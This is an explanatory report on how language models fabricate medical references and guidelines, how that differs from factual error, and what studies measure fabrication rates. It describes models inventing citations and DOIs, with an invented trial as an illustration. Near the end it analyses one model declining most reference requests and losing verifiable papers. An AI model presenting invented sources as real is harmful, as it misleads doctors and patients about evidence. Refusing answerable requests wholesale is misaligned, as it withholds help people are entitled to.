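# Fabricated sources and guidelines in medical AI, and how they differ from ordinary factual error

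## Citations, clinical guidelines and how a language model writes them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes support a medical answer by citing a paper, trial or guideline that does not exist. In an early, well-documented case, Gunther Eysenbach, founder of the medical publisher JMIR Publications, interviewed ChatGPT in early 2023 for one of his journals, *JMIR Medical Education*, and printed the exchange unedited in *The Role of ChatGPT, Generative Language Models, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

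Eysenbach asked ChatGPT to pick a highly cited article from that journal and summarise it for a medical student. The output gave a title ("Mobile Apps for Medical Education: A Review of Digital Medical Education Resources"), six authors, the year 2019, an identifying code called a DOI, and a summary of 61 apps sorted into five groups. Eysenbach then asked for a critique of the methods. The critique listed as weaknesses a convenience sample of medical students from one university and the lack of a control group, which makes no sense for a review of apps. When he pointed out the mismatch and the wrong DOI, ChatGPT produced an apology and a second DOI, which was also wrong.

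No such paper exists. Eysenbach reported in his closing commentary that he could not find it in his journals or in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical literature. Both DOIs opened real articles, one in *JMIR Medical Education* and one in *JMIR Research Protocols*, but neither article was about the topic. He added that his journals had published many very similar papers, so the invented one was believable. Because he publishes the journal, he was unusually well placed to catch it.

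Eysenbach called the episode a hallucination, meaning a confident response that the system's training data do not seem to justify. Researchers apply that word to many kinds of false output. A narrower term for this case is *fabricated reference*, which means a citation to a work that does not exist.

### Citations and identifiers

An author who cites a source for the statement that a drug prevents strokes is claiming that the source exists, that it supports the statement, and that a reader can find it and check. Doctors rely heavily on being able to check. A doctor cannot rerun a trial before writing a prescription, but she can follow the reference and see who the patients were, what dose they took and how large the benefit was.

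The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many medical journals follow, says authors should be able to attest that each reference supports the statement it accompanies. In its *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work*, the committee also tells authors to verify references against PubMed or the original source, and to cite original research where they can, because review articles do not always reflect it accurately. It does not accept AI-generated material as a primary source. The committee expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026, and its *Use of AI by Authors* makes humans responsible for everything a chatbot contributes to a manuscript, including full citations.

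The three claims can fail separately. An *unsupported citation* points to a real work that does not support the claim it is cited for. A *metadata error* gives the wrong year, author, journal or code for a real work. This wastes the reader's time, but searching for the title usually finds the paper. Human authors made both mistakes long before chatbots existed. A fabricated reference describes a work that does not exist, so the reader cannot check whether it supports the claim.

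Two kinds of code are supposed to make checking quick. One is the DOI, or digital object identifier, such as 10.2196/46885 for Eysenbach's interview. The part before the slash belongs to the registrant (here the publisher), which chooses the part after it, according to Dublin Core's *Digital Object Identifier*. The DOI still leads to the article if the article's web address changes. The other is the PMID, or PubMed identifier, a plain number that the National Library of Medicine gives each PubMed record. The library assigns these numbers in sequence, according to University of Zurich's *PMID (PubMed Identifier)*, and never reuses one, according to CSULB's *What is PMID?*.

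These codes help a reader find a known work but are much less useful for exposing an invented one, as the JMIR case shows. Both of ChatGPT's DOIs began with 10.2196, the correct prefix for that publisher, followed by five digits. The publisher numbers its articles with plain digits, so a made-up number in the right range has a fair chance of matching a real article. A made-up PMID is even more likely to match a real record. PubMed passed 35 million citations in December 2022, according to NLM Technical Bulletin's *PubMed Milestone* (2022), and PMIDs are sequential, so most numbers up to about that size will open a record.

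A working link proves little on its own. The reader has to check that the linked page shows the same title and authors as the reference. A dead link doesn't prove fabrication either, because one mistyped digit can break the DOI of a real paper. Searching for the exact title is a better test.

### Clinical guidelines

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations on how to care for patients with a given condition, issued under an organisation's name. The World Health Organization issues guidelines, as do national agencies such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and specialist societies such as the American Heart Association.

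The usual process for developing a clinical guideline is slow. The issuing body appoints a panel, which chooses specific questions, such as whether drug A prevents more deaths than drug B in adults with a given condition. Reviewers systematically search for every study relevant to each question and judge how trustworthy the results are. The panel then drafts recommendations, outside experts comment on them, and the body publishes a dated guideline, which it later revises.

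Most panels grade their recommendations to show how much weight each one carries. A widely used scheme, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers follow patients without assigning their treatment, usually starts at low. Reviewers then mark the evidence down if, for instance, the studies have serious flaws, contradict one another, cover different patients from those the recommendation is for, or include too few people for a precise answer. They can mark observational evidence up, most often because the effect is very large.

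Under GRADE, a panel rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. It makes the recommendation either strong or conditional (some panels write "weak") after considering harms, costs and what patients care about, as well as the certainty of the evidence. A panel may therefore strongly recommend a treatment for a life-threatening emergency on low-certainty evidence, because the alternative is so bad. Other bodies use different labels for much the same idea. American heart guidelines pair a class of recommendation with a lettered level of evidence, while NICE uses "offer" for its stronger recommendations and "consider" for its weaker ones.

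People outside medicine easily confuse guidelines with local protocols and single studies. A hospital writes a protocol to turn general advice into instructions for its own staff, such as which antibiotic the pharmacy stocks, who starts the infusion and whom to phone at night. Two good hospitals can have different protocols for the same condition, and neither has to match a national guideline in every detail. A single study reports what happened to one group of patients. Its authors may suggest a change in practice, but a guideline panel would weigh their result against all the others and might well decide that it doesn't justify changing the guideline.

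Guidelines can be harder to check than published papers. A published paper normally has a record in PubMed or a DOI registry. Some guidelines appear in journals and have the same records, but others are only on the issuing body's website, where a new version may replace the old one. A local protocol may exist only on the hospital's internal network. If a chatbot attributes a step to "the standard protocol" and an outsider can't find it, that is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist than failing to find a named paper in PubMed. A *fabricated guideline* is a recommendation, protocol or procedural step presented as established or official although no body issued it and it is not recognised in practice.

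Researchers can check a chatbot's answers against a real guideline if it is public. Anil, Maramba and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 24 studies of chatbots that give health information to patients. In one of those studies, researchers compared answers from ChatGPT and Google's Bard about treating hip and knee arthritis with the recommendations of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons.

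### How a language model writes a reference

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short chunk of text, such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a few digits or a punctuation mark. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far. The software picks one, usually among the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A whole answer takes hundreds or thousands of these steps.

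Training gives the model the ability to compute those probabilities. Developers feed it enormous amounts of text (roughly 300 billion words for ChatGPT, according to Eysenbach) and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. After training, the model contains the adjusted numbers but no catalogue of the papers in the text.

For a reference written this way, the arithmetic looks like this:

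P(reference) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

with each factor also depending on the user's question and any text before the reference. Every factor measures how well a token fits what precedes it. No factor measures whether the finished reference matches a record in PubMed.

The invented JMIR article is what one would expect from such a process. "Mobile Apps for Medical Education" is a very likely string of words after a request for a paper from a journal about medical education and technology. The prefix 10.2196 appears in the DOI of every article from that publisher, so a model has many chances to learn it. The digits after the slash can't be worked out from the title, and a model may have seen the right ones only a few times in training, or never. The stray critique has a similar explanation. Small samples, self-reported measures and missing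 control groups are common complaints about studies in medical education, and they appeared regardless of whether the supposed article had any participants.

Jin, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the same mechanism in *Comparison of reference management software with new artificial intelligence-based tools*. They say language models mimic the structure of real citations instead of retrieving sources, which is why the author names, titles and journal details look right. Their article favours one reference-checking product, so it is a poor guide to which tool to buy, but its account of the mechanism does not depend on that product.

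Eysenbach asked ChatGPT which database it used to match titles to DOIs. It replied that it used none and relied on its training, and that its training data might have lacked the correct DOI for this article. The first part is accurate for a model working without search. The second could be true only if the article existed. A model's explanation of its own errors is also generated text and can be wrong in the same way as the reference it is supposed to explain.

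A reference that a model writes from memory can still be correct. Some papers appear in so many thousands of reference lists that a model can reproduce their title, authors, journal and year without a mistake. But the model produces correct and invented references by the same procedure, and they look the same. *Memory-only generation* means that the model answers using only the question and what it retained from training.

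When a model searches before answering, software sends a query to a search engine or a database such as PubMed, fetches some documents and adds their text to the model's input, next to the user's question. Anil and colleagues describe one common form, retrieval-augmented generation, as fetching outside information at the moment of answering and using it to build the response. The model still writes token by token, but its input now contains the title and DOI of a real paper, so it is likely to copy them, and a reader can open the same document.

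The ChatGPT version that Eysenbach interviewed could not look anything up. Many chatbots now can, but whether one does depends on the product, its settings and sometimes the wording of the question. Readers cannot tell from a reference list alone whether the chatbot looked up the sources.

### Who meets these references

Doctors increasingly use AI to summarize medical research and standards of care. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and early February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those who answered the question about their own practice, 39% used AI for this, up from 13% in 2024, making it the most common use. The survey was voluntary and self-reported, and it did not separate tools that search from tools that answer from memory. It therefore gives some sense of how many doctors are exposed to the risk of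 invented papers, but not how many have been given one.

Patients also put health questions to chatbots. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year. KFF, a health policy research organisation, based this on SSRS's interviews with a nationally representative sample of 1,343 people in February and March 2026. A larger Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 found a lower share, one in four, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026). Either figure amounts to tens of millions of people, most of whom have less practice than a doctor in tracing a reference. Anil and colleagues warn that invented citations can mislead the very patients who try to verify what they read.

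Medical researchers encounter fabricated references when they use a chatbot to draft a manuscript or find literature, and some of these references reach print. *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (Retraction Watch, 2026) covers an analysis which found that about one in 277 PubMed-indexed papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist. Guideline writers can encounter fabricated references both in the output of any AI tool they use to search or draft and in the reference lists of the published papers they review.

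## How inventing a source differs from getting a fact wrong

A cited medical answer contains a medical claim and a reference for it, and either can be wrong while the other is right. A *factual error* is a false claim about medicine, such as a wrong dose or the wrong drug of choice, whether or not the answer names a source. A fabricated reference misstates what evidence exists, though the medical claim it accompanies may still be true.

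A reader can check three things about a medical answer that cites a source: whether the claim is true, whether the source exists, and whether the source supports the claim. The third check is possible only if the source exists, so there are six possible results. The claim is either true or false, and the source is either nonexistent, real but unsupportive, or real and supportive. A real source can support a false claim when a published study was wrong or later research superseded it.

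### One question with four answers

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reprints a test question about the best next step for a 24-year-old woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and comes to an emergency department with fever and chills. The staff take a sample to test for Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. A language model chose tetracycline. The paper marks this as wrong and gives amoxicillin as a safe and effective treatment for Lyme disease in pregnancy.

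The mistake is easy to explain. Doctors often use doxycycline, a tetracycline, to treat Lyme disease in adults who aren't pregnant. But they generally avoid tetracyclines in the second half of pregnancy because these drugs can permanently discolour the child's teeth.

The model's answer named no source. If it had, there would be four possible cases, because the answer could be right or wrong and the source real or invented. In the cases with an invented source, that source is an imaginary 2019 trial in pregnant women, with authors, a journal and a favourable result for whichever drug the answer names.

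| Answer and source | Harm | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin, with a real paper that recommends it in pregnancy | None | Nothing to catch; the reader can confirm both the drug and the paper |
| Amoxicillin, with the invented trial | The patient gets the right drug, but the doctor believes in evidence that does not exist | A search for the trial's title |
| Tetracycline, with a real paper about adults who were not pregnant | The patient gets the wrong drug, and the reference looks sound | Reading the paper, or checking the drug against a current guideline |
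| Tetracycline, with the invented trial | The patient gets the wrong drug, apparently backed by direct evidence in pregnant women | A title search exposes the trial, but only a medical check exposes the drug |

The drug causes the physical harm. The source affects the patient mainly by making the doctor more or less likely to prescribe what the answer recommends.

An invented trial can do harm even when the drug is right. The doctor may tell the patient that researchers have tested amoxicillin in a trial of women like her, or put the reference in a handout that colleagues then copy. A pharmacist who searches for the trial and finds nothing also has good reason to distrust the whole answer, including the correct drug.

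When a claim about tetracycline in pregnancy cites a real paper that doesn't support it, the error is the hardest kind to catch by looking up the citation, because the title search succeeds and the DOI works. Someone has to open the paper and notice that the study included no pregnant women.

These cases also show why researchers need to test for both failures. Scoring only the choice of drug would give full marks to an answer that recommends amoxicillin and cites an invented trial, while checking only whether references exist would give full marks to one that recommends tetracycline and cites a real paper.

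### Where the borderline kinds fall

A reference is fabricated if no single existing work fits its description. This rule settles most borderline cases.

A reference with a metadata error still cites a real source, because the work exists. So does a real title with another paper's identifier, because the title and authors still identify the paper, and an identifier only serves to locate it. An invented title is a fabricated reference even if its DOI works, as in Eysenbach's interview with ChatGPT.

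References that blend real details are harder to classify. If a reference lists a real specialist as its author, a real journal, and a title stitched together from two of her papers, it is fabricated, because no paper fits all of those details. If only the title is garbled, and the authors, journal, year and pages all fit one paper, it is a metadata error. Between these cases, the person checking has to judge how much can be wrong before the reference no longer fits the paper.

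Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, turned that judgement into a scale. They asked three models, with search switched off, for references on neurocritical care (intensive care for patients with brain injuries and similar conditions), and two specialists scored all 300. A fully accurate reference scored 0, a small slip such as a typo or wrong page scored 1, and a wrong title, author, journal or year scored 2. A reference scored 3 if the specialists could not find the work in PubMed, Google Scholar or Crossref (a registry of DOIs), or through its own DOI.

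After a calibration exercise, the specialists' scores matched for 286 of the 300 references, so trained people can apply such a scale consistently. However, Seifi and Seyfi use "hallucination" for any score of 1 or more, so the term covers both a mistyped volume number and an invented trial. Their term "fabrication", for a score of 3, is close in meaning to "fabricated reference" in this report.

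One of their findings shows how hard it can be to tell an invented source from an error about a real one. They report that three fabricated references had identifiers that resolved correctly, and they call this false reassurance. But under their coding rule, an identifier counted as correct only if it opened a publication with the cited title and authors, which is impossible for a paper that doesn't exist. The specialists may have applied the rule loosely, or these may have been badly garbled references to real papers.

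An unsupported citation refers to a real work that doesn't support the claim, so it differs from a fabricated reference. Both mislead the reader about the evidence, but a title search won't expose an unsupported citation because the work exists. The medical claim itself may be true or false.

Presenting an outdated guideline as current is a factual error rather than a fabrication, because the issuing body did publish the guideline. If the answer gives the date and says that the advice has since changed, there is no error. Afroogh, Poreesmaiel and Jiao (2025), in *Beyond the Factual vs. Hallucinatory Dichotomy*, object to sorting medical answers into factual and hallucinated, because medical knowledge keeps changing. They propose three classes: answers that people can verify now, answers that they can examine only tentatively, and predictions. The objection is fair for treatments, since the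 best antibiotic for an infection may be different in ten years. It is much weaker for references, because whether a journal published a certain trial in 2019 will not change.

An answer can also attribute an invented recommendation to a real guideline, which looks like an unsupported citation but is worse. For example, it might say that a real Lyme disease guideline recommends tetracycline in pregnancy when it does not. Although the reference is real, the recommendation is still a fabricated guideline because no body issued it.

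A retracted source is a paper that a journal has formally withdrawn, usually leaving it online with a notice. The paper exists, so it is not a fabricated reference. It resembles an unsupported citation, because the journal no longer stands behind the findings. Journals sometimes retract a real paper because its authors made up the patients in the trial it reports. In the Lyme example, neither the paper nor the trial exists.

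### Whether the difference matters

The argument for treating invented sources as a separate failure has four premises:

1. The truth of the medical claim does not settle whether the source exists, and the existence of the source does not settle the claim.
2. An invented source affects a reader's beliefs in a way that a wrong fact alone does not.
3. A person with no medical training can look up whether a work exists.
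4. Correcting an invented source takes different work from correcting a wrong fact.

If these differences hold, researchers should count the two failures separately, and developers should not expect one fix to cover both. The main objection is that an invented reference is just another factual error. "A 2019 trial found tetracycline safe in pregnancy" is a false statement about the world, and the model generated it the same way it generated the drug's name.

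The objection barely weakens the premise about truth. Amoxicillin is the right drug whether or not the 2019 trial exists, and calling both statements "facts" doesn't change that. But the two statements are only logically independent. A model trained on little text about Lyme disease in pregnancy may well get both the drug and the reference wrong. If researchers find both errors in the same answers, the errors are correlated but still distinct.

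The premise about belief needs more care. A citation should change a reader's confidence according to how much more likely it is to appear beside a true claim than beside a false one:

odds after seeing the citation = odds before × P(citation, if the claim is true) ÷ P(citation, if the claim is false)

If a model would produce an equally impressive reference either way, the last two terms cancel and the reader should be no more confident than before. A reader who takes the reference for a real trial will use a much larger ratio. Suppose she starts at even odds and treats a trial as nine times likelier to turn up if the claim is true. She ends at nine to one, or 90% confidence, with no evidence at all. (The nine is only an illustration.)

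She also now falsely believes that somebody has studied the question in pregnant women. "Give tetracycline" alone would not have given her that belief. But a confident tone or a detailed explanation can also raise a reader's confidence without evidence, so the difference between inventing a source and getting a fact wrong may be one of degree. Experiments are needed to measure how much invented references sway people.

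The premise about checking is stronger. Seifi and Seyfi used specialists, so their study does not prove that laypeople could check references, but comparing a title, a list of authors and a year with a database record requires no knowledge of neurology. Software can also do much of this. There is no comparable database of true medical claims. Someone rejecting tetracycline has to know that pregnancy changes the choice of drug, or find the right guideline and apply it to this patient.

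Some factual errors, however, are easy to check. Anyone can read a maximum dose off a drug's label, for example. And a failed search doesn't prove that a work doesn't exist, because conference papers, theses and articles in small journals may be missing from the main databases. Seifi and Seyfi asked for peer-reviewed papers from 2020 onwards, and failing to find such a paper in several databases is fairly good evidence that it doesn't exist.

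An editor can correct the factual error in the Lyme answer by replacing "tetracycline" with "amoxicillin". The invented trial has no correct details to restore, so the editor has to find a real source that supports the claim or leave the claim uncited. Swapping in a real paper with a similar title, without reading it, may only replace a fabricated reference with a real one that doesn't support the claim.

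The objection is more persuasive about repairing the model itself, since better training data or letting the model search before it answers could reduce both failures. But some repairs affect only one. For example, a program that deletes every reference without a matching database record would remove the invented trial but leave the error about tetracycline.

Invented sources and factual errors have a common origin, so it makes sense to study their causes together. But that doesn't justify counting them together, because the people who check and correct the answers have to do different work for each.

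### The view that the output is indifferent to truth

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater go further than the objection above. In a 2024 article, which Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* discusses, they apply the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars and bullshitters to chatbots. A liar has to pay attention to the truth because he wants people to believe something he thinks is false, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true.

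They start from the premise that a language model is designed to produce text that resembles human writing. Such text need not be true, so they conclude that the model produces all its output without concern for truth, including the sentences that happen to be correct. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests a system that normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. They are confident only of the weaker version of their claim, that concern for truth is absent. The stronger version, that the chatbot misleads people about what it is doing, depends on whether a chatbot can have intentions, which they consider open to dispute.

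On this view, all four Lyme answers have the same defect. Even amoxicillin with a real paper came from an indifferent process.

One reply, *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, argues that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit applies to agents and that a language model isn't one. It recommends analysing the structure of these systems instead, and says the danger is simulated expertise without logical grounding. Hicks and his co-authors anticipate part of this objection. They admit that a rock doesn't care about truth either, and that nobody would call it a bullshitter, but they answer that a chatbot, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences that look like assertions. That answer seems good enough for the weak version, although "indifferent" then means little more than "not designed to track the truth".

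More importantly, the view concerns how text is produced, while the four cases concern whether the text is right. Frankfurt wrote, in a passage that Language Log quotes, that bullshit need not be false. The label therefore can't distinguish amoxicillin from tetracycline, or a real paper from an invented one, and someone who accepts everything Hicks and his co-authors say about the process still has to make those distinctions.

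Some evidence also suggests that the process is at least slightly sensitive to whether a paper exists. Seifi and Seyfi found that 54.1% of the fabricated references came without a DOI or PMID, against 26.0% of the others. The pattern held for GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 but not for DeepSeek-V3, which supplied an identifier with all eight of its fabricated references. The most likely explanation is that a widely cited paper appears in the training text many times with its DOI attached, while an invented paper never does. Hicks and his co-authors could accept this, since they allow that a bullshitter may be right more often than chance. Their view still supports checking the references that look right as well as the ones that look odd.

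### What "fabricated" means in research misconduct

In everyday English, to fabricate something usually means to invent it on purpose, and it is unclear whether a language model has purposes. US rules on research misconduct are a useful comparison because they define fabrication separately from intent. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees these rules for research funded by the Public Health Service.

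The Code of Federal Regulations' section *Fabrication* (2024) defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". The section is part of HHS's revised rule, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which took effect on 1 January 2025 and applies to allegations that institutions receive on or after 1 January 2026.

The definition does not mention references. The Office of Research Integrity's examples are invented records, such as interviews that never took place and progress notes for imaginary patient visits. In a systematic review, which pools earlier studies, an invented study would literally be made-up data, but an invented reference in the introduction to a laboratory paper fits the wording less well.

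Funders nevertheless apply the word "fabrication" to references. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, listed "fabricated citations" as a kind of research misconduct in a 2025 notice, according to University of Maine's *NIH Notice*. In May 2026, NIH (2026) and ORI staff wrote more cautiously that presenting nonexistent AI-generated references "overtly as real" could constitute data fabrication. One university's student code, *Fabrication*, is broader than the federal definition. It lists making up a source and citing a source that does not exist as separate violations, so a student who copies an invented reference from a chatbot can break the code without inventing anything.

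To find misconduct under the federal rule, an institution must show that a person made something up, that this was a significant departure from accepted practice, and that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. It must prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) explains that acting recklessly requires indifference to a risk that the person actually knew about. So an author who pastes in a chatbot's references without checking them is careless but not reckless if she didn't know that chatbots invent references, and may be reckless if she did. As funders and journals publish more warnings, it becomes harder to believe that an author didn't know.

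Honest error is not misconduct under the rule. HHS had proposed to define it as "a mistake made in good faith" (as quoted in the National Law Review), but dropped the definition after most commenters on that point called it unnecessary. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) advises institutions to consider, among other things, whether the problem happened once or forms a pattern, and whether the person took reasonable steps to correct it. One invented reference that the author promptly corrects would therefore look much more like honest error than a dozen across several papers.

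AI has not changed this framework. The Office of Research Integrity has published guidance on generative AI in misconduct cases, which the consultancy Ankura dates to 14 August 2026 in *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*. Ankura reports that the guidance creates no new category of AI misconduct and does not change the legal standard. The person who submits the paper is still responsible for it. NIH also quotes a National Science Foundation policy under which misconduct includes acts a person commits through AI tools.

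The federal rule is a helpful model for describing chatbots because it separates what someone made up from that person's state of mind. *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, an article in a Cambridge University Press journal, warns that "unintentional" fabrication by researchers might become more common, a phrase that would make no sense if "fabrication" always implied intent. Likewise, "fabricated reference" implies nothing about what, if anything, the model intended. "Nonexistent reference" would be more neutral, but "fabricated" is the usual term in the medical literature and is safe enough to use once defined this way.

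### Kim and colleagues' taxonomy

Kim and colleagues define medical hallucination broadly, as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content. They group twelve types of hallucination into five clusters: factual errors, outdated references, spurious correlations, incomplete chains of reasoning, and fabricated sources or guidelines.

Kim and colleagues usefully separate fabricated sources and guidelines from factual errors, giving them their own cluster with two types, research hallucination and procedural hallucination. Their example of research hallucination is an answer about a new cancer drug that cites a nonexistent Phase III trial showing 90% efficacy. Phase III trials are the large, late-stage trials that usually come before a drug is approved. For procedural hallucination, a user asks how to perform a laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the keyhole operation to remove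 a gallbladder. The answer includes a step that no surgeon recognises, applying the instrument disinfectant glutaraldehyde to the gallbladder before removing it.

The boundaries of the cluster are loose, however. Kim and colleagues define research hallucination as "misinterpreting or fabricating research data", so an answer that inflates a real trial's result belongs to the same type as one that invents the trial, although a title search would catch only the invention. Their definition of procedural hallucination covers any error in describing a procedure, which would include putting two real steps in the wrong order. The glutaraldehyde answer cites no reference to look up. It is a factual error about surgery, and also a fabricated guideline if the answer presents the step as part of the standard operation. The premise about checking fails here, because a layperson would struggle to rule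 the step out and a surgeon would reject it at once.

Kim and colleagues place a clear example of an invented guideline in their cluster for outdated references. In the example, an answer tells a doctor to start a certain drug for high blood pressure "according to the 2023 HPC guidelines". They describe this as quoting "a non-existent or outdated protocol", but those are different failures. Some body issued an outdated guideline, and a newer version may correct it, whereas a guideline that never existed belongs in the cluster named for fabricated sources or guidelines.

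Two more examples don't fit the taxonomy neatly. It classifies a false statement that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved a drug as a factual error, although the statement invents an official decision. A layperson could check such a statement in a public database. Tetracycline for the pregnant woman looks like a plain factual error but fits best under incomplete chains of reasoning, because the example in that category also involves a pregnant patient who receives an unsafe drug.

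These problems probably arise because Kim and colleagues group the types by both cause and appearance. An invented guideline that a model writes from memory can count as an outdated reference because of its cause, or as a fabricated source because of what it is. Many of the examples use placeholders such as "drug X", so they illustrate the types without showing that any model produced those answers. A count of fabricated sources based on this taxonomy would include misreadings of real trials and leave out the invented blood pressure guideline.

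## How often models invent references, and why

Researchers began counting ChatGPT's fabricated references in 2023, within months of its release. Gravel and colleagues checked 59 references from ChatGPT's answers to medical questions and found that 41 did not exist. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had ChatGPT write short medical papers containing 115 references, and 47% of them were invented. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports that Walters and Wilder looked beyond medicine, checking 636 references in short literature reviews on 42 topics, and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

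Developers have replaced those models, but studies from 2026 still find high rates of invented references when newer models answer from memory. The rate depends heavily on the model, on what researchers ask for and on what they count as an invention, so no single percentage describes language models in general.

### Twenty-six models and 69 passages

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published papers in ten fields, from cardiology to public health. They replaced one reference in each passage with a placeholder. Each model had to supply the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year, and PMID or DOI.

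Eight developers released the models between March 2023 and May 2026. None of the models could search the web. Together they produced 24,518 usable responses. Software looked up every title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex (another index of scholarly papers) and Google Scholar, and people reviewed each possible match. Each response then fell into one of four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Share of responses |
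|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The title matches no indexed paper | 55.4% |
| Verifiable | The paper is real, and at least one identifier leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title is real, but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Declined | The model gave no reference | 1.7% |

The first class corresponds closely to fabricated references, although a real paper could fall into it if the model garbled the title badly enough. Partial matches are metadata errors. In one, a model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease but the PMID of an orthodontics paper.

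The 55.4% average covers everything from flagship systems to very small models. The lowest rate was 10.2%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the highest was 98.4%, for Ministral 3B, which never produced a verifiable reference. The five models released in 2026 had a combined rate of 35.3% and appear in the table below with some older ones. The "answered only" column excludes responses in which the model declined.

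| Model and release date | Fabricated, all responses | Declined | Fabricated, answered only | Author list correct, verifiable references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 61.2% | 0.1% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 35.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 13.0% | 2.6% | 13.3% | 28.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | 32.7% | 14.9% | 38.4% | 61.8% |
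| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 36.4% | 0.5% | 36.6% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 18.5% | 0.3% | 18.6% | 78.7% |
| Mistral Small, March 2026 | 71.4% | 0.0% | 71.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 14.5% | 0.2% | 14.5% | 68.4% |
| Grok 4.3, April 2026 | 40.2% | 0.2% | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 10.2% | 52.1% | 21.3% | 73.5% |

Newer models generally did better, though not steadily. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fabricated references about as often as GPT-4o, which is a year and a half older, but GPT-5.5, four months later, fabricated them less than half as often. Wherever a developer supplied models of several sizes, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. For Alibaba's Qwen3, 0.9% of references were verifiable in the version with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), compared with 12.9% in the version with 235 billion.

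Models often got details wrong even when they cited a real paper. Among the verifiable references, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. The model usually gave the correct first author and made up the coauthors. Topaz and colleagues did not penalise author lists shortened with "et al.", so a model could have avoided this error by using it after the first author.

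Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced almost the same share of verifiable references, 77.6% and 76.6%. But Opus 4.6 got every field right in 54.6% of its responses, the best result of any model, compared with 19.9% for Sonnet 4.5. That share was 14.9% across all 26 models and 31.8% across the five from 2026. Metadata errors such as invented coauthors still credit the work to the wrong people.

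The choice of passages probably made the test harder than ordinary use. In 50 of the 69, the deleted reference was a published fabrication, and Topaz and colleagues chose those passages to see whether the same text would lead models to fabricate again. There may be no real paper that supports some of the sentences, and in those cases the only good response was to decline. In the other 19 passages, the deleted references were real. Topaz and colleagues adjusted for some models seeing a different mix of passages, which barely changed the results, but the adjustment doesn't show how often models would fabricate on ordinary passages alone.

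The study has other limits. The prompts demanded complete bibliographic details, which people chatting with a model may not ask for. The number of responses per model ranged from 382 to 1,378, so small gaps between models mean little. The researchers did not check whether the real papers supported the passages, so some of the 30.9% may be unsupported citations. Chatbots that search before answering may do better.

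### Declining to answer

*Abstention* is when a model declines to give a reference or an answer it cannot support. Only two of the 26 models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5, abstained at all often, and their responses stated that they could not supply reliable bibliographic details. The other 24 abstained less than 3% of the time, and most never did.

Fabrication rates are easy to misread when a model declines some requests. If Claude Opus 4.8 received 1,000 requests and behaved as it did in the test, it would decline 521 and answer 479, and 102 of those answers would contain a fabricated reference. That is 10.2% of all requests but 21.3% of the ones it answered. The lower rate is useful to a hospital estimating how many fabricated references to expect per thousand requests, while a doctor who already has a reference on her screen needs the higher one.

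Counting only answered requests, Opus 4.8 fabricated 21.3% of its answers, while Opus 4.6, which almost never declined, fabricated 18.6%. This is surprising, because a model that declines when it is least likely to be right should do better on the requests it answers. However, with only 382 responses, the difference could easily be chance. Compared with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 produced 83 fewer fabricated references per thousand requests but also 428 fewer verifiable ones. If the two models were otherwise equally good, it lost about five real papers for each invention it avoided. That is a large assumption, since nobody knows what Opus 4.8 would have written in the cases it declined.

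### Ten papers on a topic

Seifi and Seyfi asked three models for ten papers from 2020 or later on each of ten topics in neurocritical care. Of the 300 references, 85 (28.3%) did not exist. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. The prompt prohibited fabrication but also required exactly ten references per topic, so a model could not give fewer without breaking an instruction.

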